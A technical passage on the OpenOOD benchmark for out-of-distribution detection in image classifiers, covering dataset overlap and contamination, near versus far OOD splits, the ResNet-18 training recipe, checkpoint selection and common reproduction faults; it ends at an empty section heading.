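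Overlap limits the score that a sensible detector can reach. Suppose a share p of the OOD images really shows ID classes, and the detector scores them like any other ID image. It then wins only half of the comparisons between those images and the ID test images, so

$$\text{AUROC}\le 1-\frac{p}{2}$$

Without the filter, p would be about 12% for CIFAR-10, and the AUROC limit would be 94%. CIFAR-100 overlaps more with Tiny ImageNet. The 2022 version of *OpenOOD* removed 2,502 Tiny ImageNet images, a quarter of the total, from the CIFAR-100 benchmark. Leaving them in would have capped the AUROC at 87.5%. Because the overlap differs between ID datasets, each needs its own list of exclusions.

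The lists originated in a 2021 paper that introduced UDG, one of the training methods in the benchmark. That paper's own benchmarks, SCOOD, handle the overlap differently. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) describes them as re-sorting the test images into ID and OOD by content. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a Tiny ImageNet picture of a cat stays in the test as an ID image, and a detector scores lower if it flags the picture as OOD. So scores on SCOOD and OpenOOD aren't comparable, even where the dataset names match.

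Zhang and colleagues also filtered the outlier data. For CIFAR, they started with the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and used WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, to remove 203 classes related to CIFAR's. The remaining 597 make up TIN-597, which contains no Tiny ImageNet classes despite its name. ImageNet-800 consists of every ImageNet-1K class outside ImageNet-200. The benchmark does not allow outlier data for ImageNet-1K, because it is hard to find images that overlap with neither the 1,000 classes nor the test sets.

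The OOD classes for training, validation and testing must be disjoint, or the leak in the 2022 version will recur. Sharing test classes with the validation data does less damage than sharing them with the training outliers, but it still affects the results. If apples appear in both the validation and test data, for example, a setting that happens to separate them from the ID classes during tuning will do so again at test time.

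The v1.5 splits take their OOD validation images from Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR and from OpenImage-O for ImageNet. Both collections also supply OOD test images, though from different classes. Tuning a detector on the validation images therefore gives it some information about how one test dataset looks, but not about its classes.

### Near and far

For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues grouped the OOD datasets by content. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are near-OOD because, like CIFAR-10, they show specific objects. Digits, textures and scenes are far-OOD because they differ from the ID images in both subject and low-level statistics. The two CIFAR datasets are the closest pair. Both are subsets of Tiny Images, an older collection, so their images differ mainly in subject.

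ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied, from sea lions to violins, that it is hard to say whether a plant is near to or far from them. Zhang and colleagues instead sorted the datasets by how well detectors performed on them, calling the hard ones near-OOD and the easy ones far-OOD. Detectors therefore do worse on near-OOD data for ImageNet by definition, whereas for CIFAR this is an empirical finding.

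On CIFAR-100, the far group often isn't easier to detect than the near group. Nine of the twenty post-hoc detectors in the v1.5 results score higher on the near group. MSP gets 80.27% on near and 77.76% on far, and energy gets 80.91% and 79.77%. "Far" on CIFAR means that the images look unlike the training images to a person, which may not match how a network separates them.

The groups also changed between the first version, in 2022, and v1.5. In the far group for CIFAR, v1.5 replaced FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, with SVHN. For ImageNet-1K, it added iNaturalist and OpenImage-O to the far group. The "near-OOD average" also covers different images in the two versions.

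### ImageNet-200 and Tiny ImageNet

ImageNet-200 and Tiny ImageNet each take 200 classes from ImageNet-1K, but the lists differ. ImageNet-200 uses ordinary ImageNet photographs from the classes in ImageNet-R, a dataset of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. It has at most 1,300 training images per class, about 260,000 in total. Tiny ImageNet has 500 training images per class, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

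*GROOD* (ElAraby, Sahoo and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a gradient-based detector, describes ImageNet-200 as having "200 classes, 64x64 resolution". But it also reports using OpenOOD's trained networks and gives the benchmark's ID accuracy of 86.37%, so the 64-pixel figure is probably an error taken from Tiny ImageNet rather than a sign of a different experiment. If a reader trained a new network on 64-pixel images to match this description, the results would not be comparable with those in any existing table.

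The mistake is easy to make because the README of the OpenOOD repository names the OOD datasets for ImageNet-200 but gives no image count or input size. The image lists that come with the code show the classes and the count. The size of the network's first filters is a clue to the input size. A standard ResNet-18 for full-size photographs, which usually takes 224-by-224-pixel crops, starts with 7-by-7 filters, while versions for small pictures usually start with 3-by-3 filters.

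### The full-spectrum variant

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, objected that researchers either left images with a covariate shift out of the test or counted them as OOD, although machine learning aims to generalise beyond the training data. Their full-spectrum setting counts them as ID. OpenOOD v1.5 offers it for ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K, with the same OOD datasets as before and three additions to the ID side:

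- ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as blur and noise. It has 15 types at five severities, and the benchmark samples 10,000 images evenly from the 75 combinations.
- ImageNet-R adds changes of style, with all of its roughly 30,000 images.
- ImageNet-V2 adds about 10,000 photographs that its makers collected afresh by following ImageNet's procedure.

On ImageNet-1K, the full-spectrum ID test set combines about 50,000 shifted images with 45,000 ordinary ones. On ImageNet-200, only about a fifth of the ImageNet-C and ImageNet-V2 images, about 4,000 in all, belong to the right 200 classes, whereas every ImageNet-R image does. ImageNet-R therefore makes up about 70% of the ID test images, compared with about a third on ImageNet-1K. A full-spectrum AUROC on ImageNet-200 mostly measures whether a detector accepts drawings and sculptures as ID, so the number of classes alone doesn't explain why it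 differs from the ImageNet-1K figure.

### Resizing artifacts

LSUN-R and TIN-R, the resized LSUN and ImageNet pictures released with ODIN, contain artifacts from incorrect resizing. Shrinking a photograph without smoothing it first, for example, typically leaves jagged edges. *CSI* (2020), which introduced the contrastive training method of that name, reports that simple statistics of the input are enough to detect the LSUN-R and TIN-R pictures. *CSI* used corrected versions, LSUN (FIX) and ImageNet (FIX), while OpenOOD v1.5 drops the faulty sets.

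Dropping them doesn't remove the risk entirely. A CIFAR classifier takes 32-by-32-pixel inputs, so the software has to shrink every Tiny ImageNet, Textures and Places365 image, while CIFAR images are already that size. Two research groups that shrink the images by different methods are in effect testing on different OOD data.

### Known objects in the OOD sets

An image in an OOD dataset can still show one of the classifier's classes. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD datasets for ImageNet-1K. Sometimes a whole OOD class overlaps with an ImageNet-1K class, as "hayfield" in Places does with "hay" and "rainbow lorikeet" in SSB-hard does with "lorikeet". In other cases the OOD class is not an ImageNet-1K class, but some of its images show one. For example, the "striped" images in Textures often show zebras.

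The table shows their counts beside later measurements by Rozumnyi and colleagues, who tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large pretrained transformer. Rozumnyi and colleagues define FPR@95 as the share of OOD images a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID images. The third column gives the FPR@95 of a hypothetical detector that rejects every truly OOD image but accepts 95% of the images containing ID objects, as it would for any ID image. This equals 95% of the second column.

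| OOD dataset | Images with an ID object | FPR@95 of the imaginary detector | Best measured FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% | 25.3% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 39.5% | 33.1% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% | 21.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| NINCO | 0% | 0% | 16.9% |

On Places and SSB-hard, the best real detector beats the hypothetical one, which it can only do by flagging many images that contain ID objects as OOD. Choosing the detector with the lowest FPR@95 on such data therefore partly favors detectors that reject objects from the classifier's training classes. The differences on Textures and iNaturalist are small enough to be sampling error.

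Whether that is a mistake depends on the definition of OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as OOD only if no ID object appears anywhere in it, even in the background. One of their examples shows a flying fox, a large bat, with oranges behind it. A Vision Transformer recognised the oranges and accepted the image as ID, which the benchmark scored as an error. A ResNet-50 classified the bat as a squirrel monkey with low confidence, and the benchmark scored its rejection of the image as correct. One could defend the old labels by arguing that a classifier meant to name the main subject should reject the bat even with oranges behind it, but this argument does not work for the hayfield.

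Contamination also hides differences between detectors, because it can inflate the measured error of a better-informed score more. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their sample of Species, a set of animals, plants and fungi, the FPR@95 of a Vision Transformer fell by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 points with the better-informed Mahalanobis score. On Places, the drops were 19.6 and 26.3 points.

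ImageNet-200 has a further complication for methods that train on ImageNet-800. If the known objects in SSB-hard are spread evenly over the 1,000 ImageNet classes, about 8% of its images contain one of the 200 ID classes and about 33% contain one of the 800 outlier classes. The even spread is a guess, but the photographs overlap with the ImageNet classes more than the class lists suggest, so a gain from outlier data on SSB-hard is worth checking on NINCO.

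In response, Bitterwolf and colleagues built a clean dataset called NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". They chose 64 classes, more than half of them from Species, and inspected every image themselves. Beside each image they saw a Vision Transformer's top five predictions, which reminded them which of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to look for. They discarded ambiguous images and kept 5,879. ImageNet-200's classes are all among those 1,000, so NINCO suits both benchmarks.

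Some of the dataset's classes are also hard to distinguish from in-distribution images. With the Mahalanobis score, the Vision Transformer accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which networks often mistake for sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which they mistake for bagels. An average over the dataset hides these failures, so Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting results for each class.

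They also supply 17 sets of synthetic images as "unit tests". A ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, trained only on ImageNet-1K accepted every all-black image as ID with the Mahalanobis score but rejected them all with MSP. A covered camera lens would trigger this failure, and none of the natural-image datasets in OpenOOD would reveal it.

### New classes or a new look

A dataset free of ID objects can still differ from the training images in style, framing or source, and a detector may react to those differences. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to isolate the effect of new classes (semantic shift). They drew their OOD images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet-1K also comes from, so that the ID and OOD images had been collected the same way.

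ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images in 637 classes. It excludes the 1,000 ID classes and all their broader and narrower terms in WordNet. It also excludes everything under "organism", because WordNet categorizes living things inconsistently. For instance, "herbivore" is not listed above "cattle". Selecting the remaining classes that a person can tell from the ID classes by sight took 20 hours, and ruled out the viola because it looks too much like the violin. Removing mislabelled images took six more hours. ImageNet-OOD has no animal or plant classes, whereas NINCO has many, so the two datasets complement each other.

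Yang and colleagues ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives AUROC for seven of the detectors, averaged over the networks. ViM combines features with logits. In the last column, ImageNet-R replaces the ordinary in-distribution images, so a good detector should accept ImageNet-R's drawings of known objects and flag the photographs of new objects.

| Detector | ImageNet-1K against OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1K against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD |
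|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |
| KNN | 76.0% | 59.3% | 36.9% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 35.0% |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beats MSP by 5.5 points and ViM beats it by 4.3, but neither beats MSP on ImageNet-OOD. The results in the last column are worse still, with every value below 50%. The detectors there tend to rate a drawing of a known object as more out-of-distribution than a photograph of an unknown one, though MSP makes this mistake least often.

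Drawings may lie further from the training images, so Yang and colleagues also compared images at similar distances. They measured distance with a separate network trained without labels on other photographs, and split ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 subsets each. At similar distances, ViM, energy and ReAct still flagged ImageNet-R more readily than ImageNet-OOD.

Another experiment used five ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has no known classes, so every detector should score around 50%. The detectors did so on ImageNet-OOD, but they rated blurred ImageNet-C images as less familiar than ordinary photographs, and noisy ones as more familiar. The scores evidently depend in part on pixel differences that affect a network's output even without training.

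Yang and colleagues' conclusion that modern detectors bring little practical benefit over MSP goes further than their data. They used the settings from each detector's original paper on all 13 networks, which puts adjustable methods at a disadvantage. This probably contributed to ReAct's 63.4%, since Zhang and colleagues report 77.38% for a tuned ReAct on the near-OOD sets with a ResNet-50. Bitterwolf and colleagues also found several detectors clearly better than MSP on NINCO with a pretrained Vision Transformer. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that on the convolutional networks much of the advantage over MSP appears on OOD images from a different source and disappears when the source is the same. OpenOOD's results for a ResNet-50 show a similar pattern, with ASH ahead of MSP by 10.5 points on far-OOD data and by 2.2 on near-OOD data.

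Yang and colleagues compared how the maximum logit and MSP rank the same images, and found almost no difference on the OOD images. The maximum logit's small gain on ImageNet-OOD came instead from ranking misclassified ID images as more familiar. This raises AUROC but does not help a user who wants a warning about wrong answers.

In the CIFAR benchmarks, every far-OOD dataset differs from the ID images in appearance as well as class. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 pair comes closest to changing only the class, so its score is worth checking separately before the averages.

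### Errors in the ImageNet validation set

The ID images also contain errors. ReImageNet, a recent project that relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, could not assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues reviewed these images for *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. Two annotators judged each image using a description from a language model, a reverse image search and examples of similar ID classes, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They confirmed 655 images as OOD, found a valid ID object in 962 and left 980 as ambiguous. One of the 655 shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, but is labelled "electric ray".

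The 655 images hardly matter as noise in the standard benchmark. They make up 1.3% of the validation set and, by the formula above, lower a perfect detector's AUROC by about 0.7 points. The contamination of SSB-hard lowers it by about 21 points.

However, the 655 images are a very hard test set. The best of the 21 detectors accepts 65.0% of them on EVA02-L, compared with 18.8% for ImageNet-OOD and 16.9% for NINCO. With a ResNet-50, the best detector accepts 80.2%. The small sample does not explain these high rates, since the margin of error is just under four points.

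Much of the difficulty comes from how the images were selected. Each had already fooled the people who checked ImageNet's labels, and more than half show a close relative of the labeled class, such as another breed or a sister species. The training images were collected in a similar way and probably contain similar errors. If some barbs are labeled "electric ray" there too, a network that accepts a barb is repeating what it learned. A high FPR@95 on these images may therefore reflect ImageNet's labels as much as the detector, and it is a poor guide to how often a detector would miss an ordinary unknown object.

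## Training the ResNet-18 step by step

A standard CIFAR run updates the network's weights 39,100 times. Zhang and colleagues trained each CIFAR model on a single Quadro RTX 6000, a workstation graphics card with 24 GB of memory, and used two for ImageNet models. Even someone who only downloads the trained networks needs the details of the architecture and image preparation, because a network loaded into slightly different code can run without an error and give wrong scores.

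### Eight residual blocks

A ResNet consists mainly of residual blocks. Each block computes a correction F(x) and adds it to its input x:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+F(x))$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. F contains two 3-by-3 convolutions with another ReLU between them. Batch normalization follows each convolution and rescales every channel to a standard mean and spread. If F(x) is zero, the block passes its input on unchanged. The direct path from x to y also carries gradients back to the early layers, which makes deep networks much easier to train.

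A ResNet-18 has eight blocks in four groups of two. Their 16 convolutions, the first convolution and the last layer make up the 18 layers in the name. From one group to the next, the number of channels doubles and the grid of positions halves in height and width. (Where the shape changes, an extra 1-by-1 convolution brings x to the new shape so that the addition works. By convention it doesn't count towards the 18.)

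The table shows how the grid changes through each of the two versions of the network. The last column is for a CIFAR image in the wrong version. The stride is the distance between neighbouring positions of a filter.

| | 32-pixel version | 224-pixel version | 224-pixel version, CIFAR image |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 3×3 filters, stride 1: 32×32 | 7×7 filters, stride 2: 112×112 | 16×16 |
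| Max pooling | none | stride 2: 56×56 | 8×8 |
| Group 1, 64 channels | 32×32 | 56×56 | 8×8 |
| Group 2, 128 channels | 16×16 | 28×28 | 4×4 |
| Group 3, 256 channels | 8×8 | 14×14 | 2×2 |
| Group 4, 512 channels | 4×4 | 7×7 | 1×1 |
| Average over the grid | 512 numbers | 512 numbers | 512 numbers |

The final average pooling produces the 512 penultimate features, which cannot be negative because they are averages of ReLU outputs. ReAct therefore needs only an upper limit on feature values, and ASH can treat the smallest features as the weakest.

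The last layer has 513 parameters per class, one weight for each of the 512 features plus a bias. This brings the whole network to 11,173,962 parameters for CIFAR-10, 11,220,132 for CIFAR-100 and 11,279,112 for ImageNet-200. Comparing the printed parameter count with these totals is a quick first check on the code.

The 32-pixel version differs from the ordinary one only in its first layers. In OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmpretrain.models.backbones.resnet_cifar*, part of an open-source vision library, the CIFAR network has a 3-by-3 first convolution with stride 1 and no max pooling. The ordinary first layers shrink the image by a factor of four in each direction before the first residual block. A large photograph keeps enough detail after this, since a dog that fills half the width of a 224-pixel image still spans 28 positions. In a CIFAR image, a dog filling half the width would shrink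 from 16 pixels to 4 positions.

The first layers can lose useful detail even though their 8-by-8 output, with 64 channels, holds 4,096 values and the picture itself has only 3,072. A single convolution has to capture everything useful in each small patch, and max pooling then keeps the strongest response in a neighbourhood without recording exactly where it was. The grid also shrinks to a single position in the last group of layers, so eight of the nine weights in most of that group's 3-by-3 filters only ever multiply the zeros around the edge.

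Because it keeps the full grid, the 32-pixel version does about 15 times as much arithmetic on a CIFAR image as the 224-pixel version would. A comment in OpenMMLab's code calls the CIFAR variant "more efficient", which makes sense only as a claim about accuracy.

### The published settings

Zhang and colleagues give the same recipe for all three small benchmarks, apart from the batch size.

| Setting | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
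|---|---|---|
| Loss | cross-entropy | cross-entropy |
| Optimizer | SGD, momentum 0.9 | SGD, momentum 0.9 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Schedule | cosine decay | cosine decay |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Batch size | 128 | 256 |
| Epochs | 100 | 100 |
| Independent runs | 3 | 3 |

This recipe trains the plain classifier that the post-hoc detectors run on. Some training methods need other settings, and for those Zhang and colleagues used the original implementations and hyperparameters where they could.

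Each update begins with a batch of training images. The network turns them into class probabilities, and the loss for an image with true class y is

$$L=-\log p_y(x)$$

A network that spreads its probability evenly over C classes has a loss of log C. The first batches should therefore give a loss near 2.3 on CIFAR-10, 4.6 on CIFAR-100 and 5.3 on ImageNet-200.

SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, then computes the gradient g of the average loss over the batch and changes the weights w. In the form that the PyTorch library uses, the two steps are

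$$v\leftarrow 0.9\,v+g+0.0005\,w,\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,v$$

where η is the learning rate. The vector v accumulates past gradients. If the gradient stayed constant, v would settle at ten times its size, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² and so on adds up to 10. The weight-decay term, 0.0005w, pulls every weight towards zero. Over a full CIFAR run, this pull alone would shrink a weight to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting value, so large weights survive only if the training images keep pushing them up.

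### The cosine schedule

The learning rate starts high, for fast progress, and ends near zero, so that the network can settle. Loshchilov and Hutter proposed the cosine form in a 2016 paper on a method called SGDR. The training library MMEngine writes it as

$$\eta_t=\eta_{\min}+\tfrac12(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

where t counts the progress so far and T is the planned total. Zhang and colleagues state only the starting rate of 0.1. With a minimum of zero, the rate is 0.1 at the start, 0.05 at the halfway point and 0 at the end. It changes slowly at both ends and fastest in the middle: after a quarter of the run it is still 0.085, and after three quarters it is down to 0.015.

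CIFAR's 50,000 training images make 390 full batches of 128 and a last batch of 80, so training takes 391 updates per epoch and 39,100 over 100 epochs. ImageNet-200, with about 260,000 images in batches of 256, needs roughly 1,016 updates per epoch.

Code can count t in epochs or in updates, as long as T uses the same unit. If t counts updates while T is 100, the learning rate falls to zero after 100 updates, within the first epoch, and under the formula it returns to 0.1 after another 100. If t counts epochs while T is 39,100, the rate barely moves from 0.1 during the whole run, so the network never gets the small final steps. A plot of the learning rate shows either mistake.

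### Settings that the paper leaves to the code

In their description of the training set-up, Zhang and colleagues leave out the augmentation, the normalization constants and the seed numbers. They also mention no warm-up, a short initial phase with a lower learning rate. Anyone retraining the network has to take these settings from the code. The paper's example command for a CIFAR-10 run combines two configuration files, one for the dataset and one for the 32-pixel ResNet-18. OpenOOD keeps the training commands for each method in a folder of scripts. Saving a copy of these files with the results is useful because a later update to the repository could change a default.

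The image augmentation probably follows common practice. For CIFAR, most training code adds a four-pixel border on every side, cuts out a random 32-by-32 square and mirrors half of the images. This allows 81 positions and two orientations, or 162 versions of each picture. ImageNet photographs are usually cropped at random sizes and shapes, scaled to 224 by 224 pixels and randomly mirrored. Anything much stronger would be a different entry in the benchmark, which lists RandAugment, AugMix and other augmentation methods separately from plain cross-entropy training.

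Normalization subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation. The usual ImageNet means are 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 for red, green and blue, and the standard deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. These values appear in *resnet18.a1_in1k / config.json*, a settings file from timm, a popular library of image models. Copying the whole file would also set the test image size to 288 pixels instead of the usual 224.

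The sources also disagree about the training length that the table gives for ImageNet-200. Zhang and colleagues specify 100 epochs, and ElAraby and colleagues, who used the released networks, give the same figure and the same batch size of 256. Abrahao describes the OpenOOD baseline for ImageNet-200 as a 90-epoch network. Abrahao's results for it with MSP, 83.34% on near-OOD and 90.13% on far-OOD data, match the published ones to two decimal places, so all three papers are probably describing the same networks. Abrahao worked in the OpenOOD code, and the figure of 90 may well come from there. The number of epochs in the ImageNet-200 training script is the one to use when reproducing the released networks.

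With T set to 90 epochs, the learning rate reaches zero at the end of training, whereas a 100-epoch run stopped at epoch 90 ends with a rate of 0.0024. In some programs, the batch size setting is the number of images per graphics card, so a setting of 128 on two cards gives the published 256. Running the same script on one card would halve the batch and double the number of updates.

### Choosing the checkpoint

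Training code usually saves copies of the network, called checkpoints, at intervals. Zhang and colleagues used the validation images to pick the "best" checkpoint but did not specify the score for choosing it. For a plain classifier, the natural choice is accuracy on the ID validation images, which keeps OOD images out of training altogether.

On CIFAR, the checkpoint is chosen by its accuracy on 1,000 images, so each image counts for 0.1 percentage points. The sampling error is about 0.7 points at an accuracy of 95% and about 1.3 points at 77%. Comparisons between two checkpoints are somewhat more precise because both classify the same images. Even so, the accuracies in the last few epochs are often so close that chance determines which checkpoint is chosen.

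This kind of luck lowers accuracy only slightly but can change the detection results. ElAraby and colleagues measured the standard deviation of several detectors' AUROC over the last 15 epochs on CIFAR-100. GradNorm scores an image by the size of a gradient.

| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis (MDS) | 0.24 | 1.05 |
| ODIN | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| GradNorm | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| ViM | 0.37 | 0.95 |

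For ViM on far-OOD data, the variation between epochs is larger than the 0.62 points that Zhang and colleagues report between separate runs. ElAraby and colleagues attribute the instability to small changes in the weights. Part of it could also be a steady trend, since on a 100-epoch schedule the learning rate is still falling from about 0.005 to zero during those epochs. Both a trend and random movement would increase the standard deviation, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

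Researchers must set the rule for choosing a checkpoint before they look at OOD test scores. Otherwise they could try 15 checkpoints and report the one where the new detector scores best. Always using the final checkpoint is a reasonable alternative under a cosine schedule, but researchers who do this should say so, because the benchmark's own numbers come from selected checkpoints.

### When to download the networks

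The networks released with OpenOOD are the better choice for testing a new post-hoc detector. Using them removes differences in training from the comparison with published detectors and makes the result easy for others to repeat. A script in the repository downloads them, and the code looks for them in `results/checkpoints` by default.

Researchers need to train their own networks to test a new training method, change the recipe or run an experiment that needs more than the three released networks per benchmark. The released ResNet-18s were all trained with plain cross-entropy, so even an existing method such as LogitNorm needs a new run on CIFAR. In that case, it makes sense to also train a plain classifier on the same machine with the same software. If its results agree with the published ones, the set-up is less likely to explain a difference between the new method's results and the benchmark's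 tables.

### The accuracy to expect

The first test of a newly trained network is its accuracy on the ID test images. Zhang and colleagues report the following means and standard deviations over three runs.

| Dataset | Mean ID accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.06% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.25% | 0.10 |
| ImageNet-200 | 86.37% | 0.08 |

On the 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images, an accuracy of 95.06% corresponds to about 445 errors, with a standard deviation of 27 images. Testing on all 10,000 images gives a slightly different accuracy and includes the images used in choosing the checkpoint.

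The reported standard deviations are too rough to serve as strict limits. With only three runs, and if accuracies are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the reported one. A CIFAR-100 network with 76.9% accuracy may therefore be sound, even though it is more than three reported standard deviations below the mean. A sensible rule of thumb is to look for a fault when the average of three runs differs from the reference by more than about one point.

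An accuracy of about 87% on ImageNet-200 is also suspicious for a supposedly plain network, which may have had extra augmentation or some other help. Training with AugMix reaches 87.01%, and training with RegMixup, which blends pairs of training images, reaches 87.25%.

Detection scores are a second way to check the training. Abrahao trained plain classifiers on CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs with three seeds and got near-OOD AUROCs of 80.25% with MSP, 80.81% with energy and 80.30% with KNN. These are all within 0.12 points of the values in Zhang and colleagues, so the recipe can be reproduced closely. But another table in Abrahao's paper gives 79.38% for energy and 77.75% for KNN after the same 100 epochs, with no explanation for the difference. The MSP score in that table, 80.27%, matches Zhang and colleagues' value, so someone who checked only MSP would have missed the discrepancy.

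### Faults and their symptoms

A ResNet-18 with first layers designed for 224-pixel images trains on CIFAR without an error, because the final average pooling produces 512 features from a grid of any size. The mistake is therefore easy to overlook, but it lowers accuracy. Loading weights from a released CIFAR network into this model does cause an error, because the 3-by-3 filters don't fit its 7-by-7 first layer.

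A half-converted network is harder to notice. The code in *resnet cifar10* changes the first convolution to 3-by-3 filters with stride 1 but keeps the max pooling. Max pooling has no weights, so this network has the same number of parameters as the correct one, and weights from the correct network can load into it without an error if the layers have the same names. The results will be wrong, because every later layer receives a grid half as wide as the one it was trained on. Printing the size of the grid just before the final average reveals the mistake, since it should be 4 by 4 for CIFAR but is 2 by 2 in the half-converted network.

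Some normalization mistakes change the input more than others. The usual CIFAR-10 constants for the red channel are a mean of 0.491 and a standard deviation of 0.247, which turn a fully red pixel, with a value of 1, into 2.06. The ImageNet constants turn it into 2.25, and forgetting normalization leaves it at 1. Another widely used set of CIFAR-10 standard deviations, all close to 0.20, turns it into about 2.5. A network will normally do fine with slightly unusual constants if it is trained and tested with the same ones. Problems arise when a downloaded network gets images normalized with different constants from those used in its training, and the usual symptom is accuracy below the published figure.

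ID accuracy can't reveal a mistake that affects only the OOD images. Suppose a program normalizes each dataset with that dataset's mean and standard deviation. The CIFAR-10 images are normalized correctly and the accuracy is 95%, but the house numbers in SVHN are normalized differently, and the detector may respond to that difference. All test images need the same normalization that was used to train the classifier.

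Batch normalization can cause a similar problem. During training it uses the mean and spread of the current batch, and at test time it should switch to averages stored during training. If someone forgets to switch it, an image's score depends on the other images in its batch. ID and OOD images usually arrive in separate batches, so batch normalization would rescale each group by its own statistics. Scoring the same image in two different batches reveals the error, because the two scores should differ only by rounding.

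Pretrained weights can be loaded by accident through a default setting or a copied line of code. On CIFAR, weights pretrained on ImageNet-1K would undermine the out-of-distribution test, since the network would already have seen the Tiny ImageNet classes. Typical signs are unusually fast progress in the first epoch and a final accuracy above the reference. A more reliable check is to create the network with two different seeds before training and compare the convolution weights, which will be identical if they are pretrained.

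Mixing up ImageNet-200 and Tiny ImageNet causes no error message, since the last layer fits either dataset. The mistake can be detected from the number of updates per epoch. With batches of 256, Tiny ImageNet's 100,000 training images take 391 updates, while ImageNet-200 takes about 1,016. The accuracy will also be too low, usually by 20 points or more for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

If a downloaded ImageNet-200 network has an accuracy of around 0.5%, which is chance for 200 classes, the labels are probably in the wrong order. The program may have numbered the class folders differently from the training code. MSP, energy and most other post-hoc scores don't use the test images' labels, so their AUROC would still be correct. At this accuracy, a normal AUROC therefore suggests a problem with the labels, while a low AUROC suggests a problem with the weights or the images.

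## What the fixed recipe controls for and what it leaves open

All the post-hoc detectors in the OpenOOD tables run on the same trained networks. KNN's 2.6-point lead over MSP on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10 must therefore come from the scoring rule, including its settings and implementation.

A small formula helps to show how far this argument goes. Write the AUROC of detector d on a network trained with recipe r as

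$$A_{rd}=\mu+\alpha_r+\beta_d+\gamma_{rd}$$

Here μ is the overall average, α_r is how much recipe r helps or hurts all detectors alike, and β_d is how good detector d is on average over many recipes. The last term, γ_rd, is how well this detector suits this recipe. Comparing detectors a and b on one recipe gives

$$A_{ra}-A_{rb}=(\beta_a-\beta_b)+(\gamma_{ra}-\gamma_{rb})$$

Fixing the recipe is meant to cancel its general effect α_r, and it does, but the γ terms remain. If they are small, the better detector on the testbed is probably better on other networks too. If they are large, that detector may only suit networks trained with plain cross-entropy. Running more seeds of the same recipe can't distinguish between the two cases.

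A detector's score can depend heavily on its implementation. GRAM, which compares correlations between a network's internal activations with those seen in training, scores 61.70% on near-OOD and 79.71% on far-OOD data for ImageNet-1K in the OpenOOD tables of Zhang and colleagues, well below MSP. Krumpl and colleagues used an implementation that follows the original method more closely and draws on intermediate layers, and in their tests GRAM has the second-best average rank of 21 detectors. They also used different OOD images and networks, so the implementation may not explain the whole difference, but GRAM's low score in the OpenOOD tables is weak evidence against the method.

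### Accuracy as a rival explanation

A training method changes the network, so comparing it with plain training needs more care. If both use the same architecture and number of epochs, better detection cannot be due to a larger network or a longer schedule. It is also less likely to be due merely to the new method producing a better classifier.

According to Krumpl and colleagues, Vaze and colleagues (2022) found a significant correlation between a network's accuracy on its known classes and its ability to recognize unknown ones. If higher accuracy itself improves detection, a new loss that raises both may have no special value for detection, and an ordinary improvement in training might have worked as well.

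One part of this effect follows from how AUROC works. A random ID test image is one that the classifier gets right with probability a, the accuracy, so

$$\text{AUROC}=a\,A_{\text{right}}+(1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

where A_right compares OOD images with correctly classified ID images and A_wrong compares them with misclassified ones. Averaged over the ImageNet networks in their study, Krumpl and colleagues report 90.72% and 67.70% for MSP, a gap of 23 points. Each extra point of accuracy therefore adds about 0.23 points to MSP's AUROC even if the two parts stay as they are. For KNN the gap is only about five points (89.13% and 83.96%), and for GRAM there is none.

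With this figure we can check whether accuracy is a plausible explanation for a particular gain. RotPred reaches 92.68% on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, 4.65 points above MSP on a plain network. Its accuracy is 95.35% against 95.06%. At 0.23 AUROC points per point of accuracy, the better classifier would supply less than 0.1 of the 4.65 points. The exchange rate comes from ImageNet and won't be exact for CIFAR, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of more than sixty to change the conclusion. (A better classifier could also raise A_right and A_wrong themselves, which this calculation leaves out.)

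G-ODIN is an even clearer case of a gain that higher accuracy can't explain. On CIFAR-100 it beats MSP on far-OOD data by almost eight points, even though it classifies less accurately than the plain network (74.46% against 77.25%).

### Exceptions to the recipe

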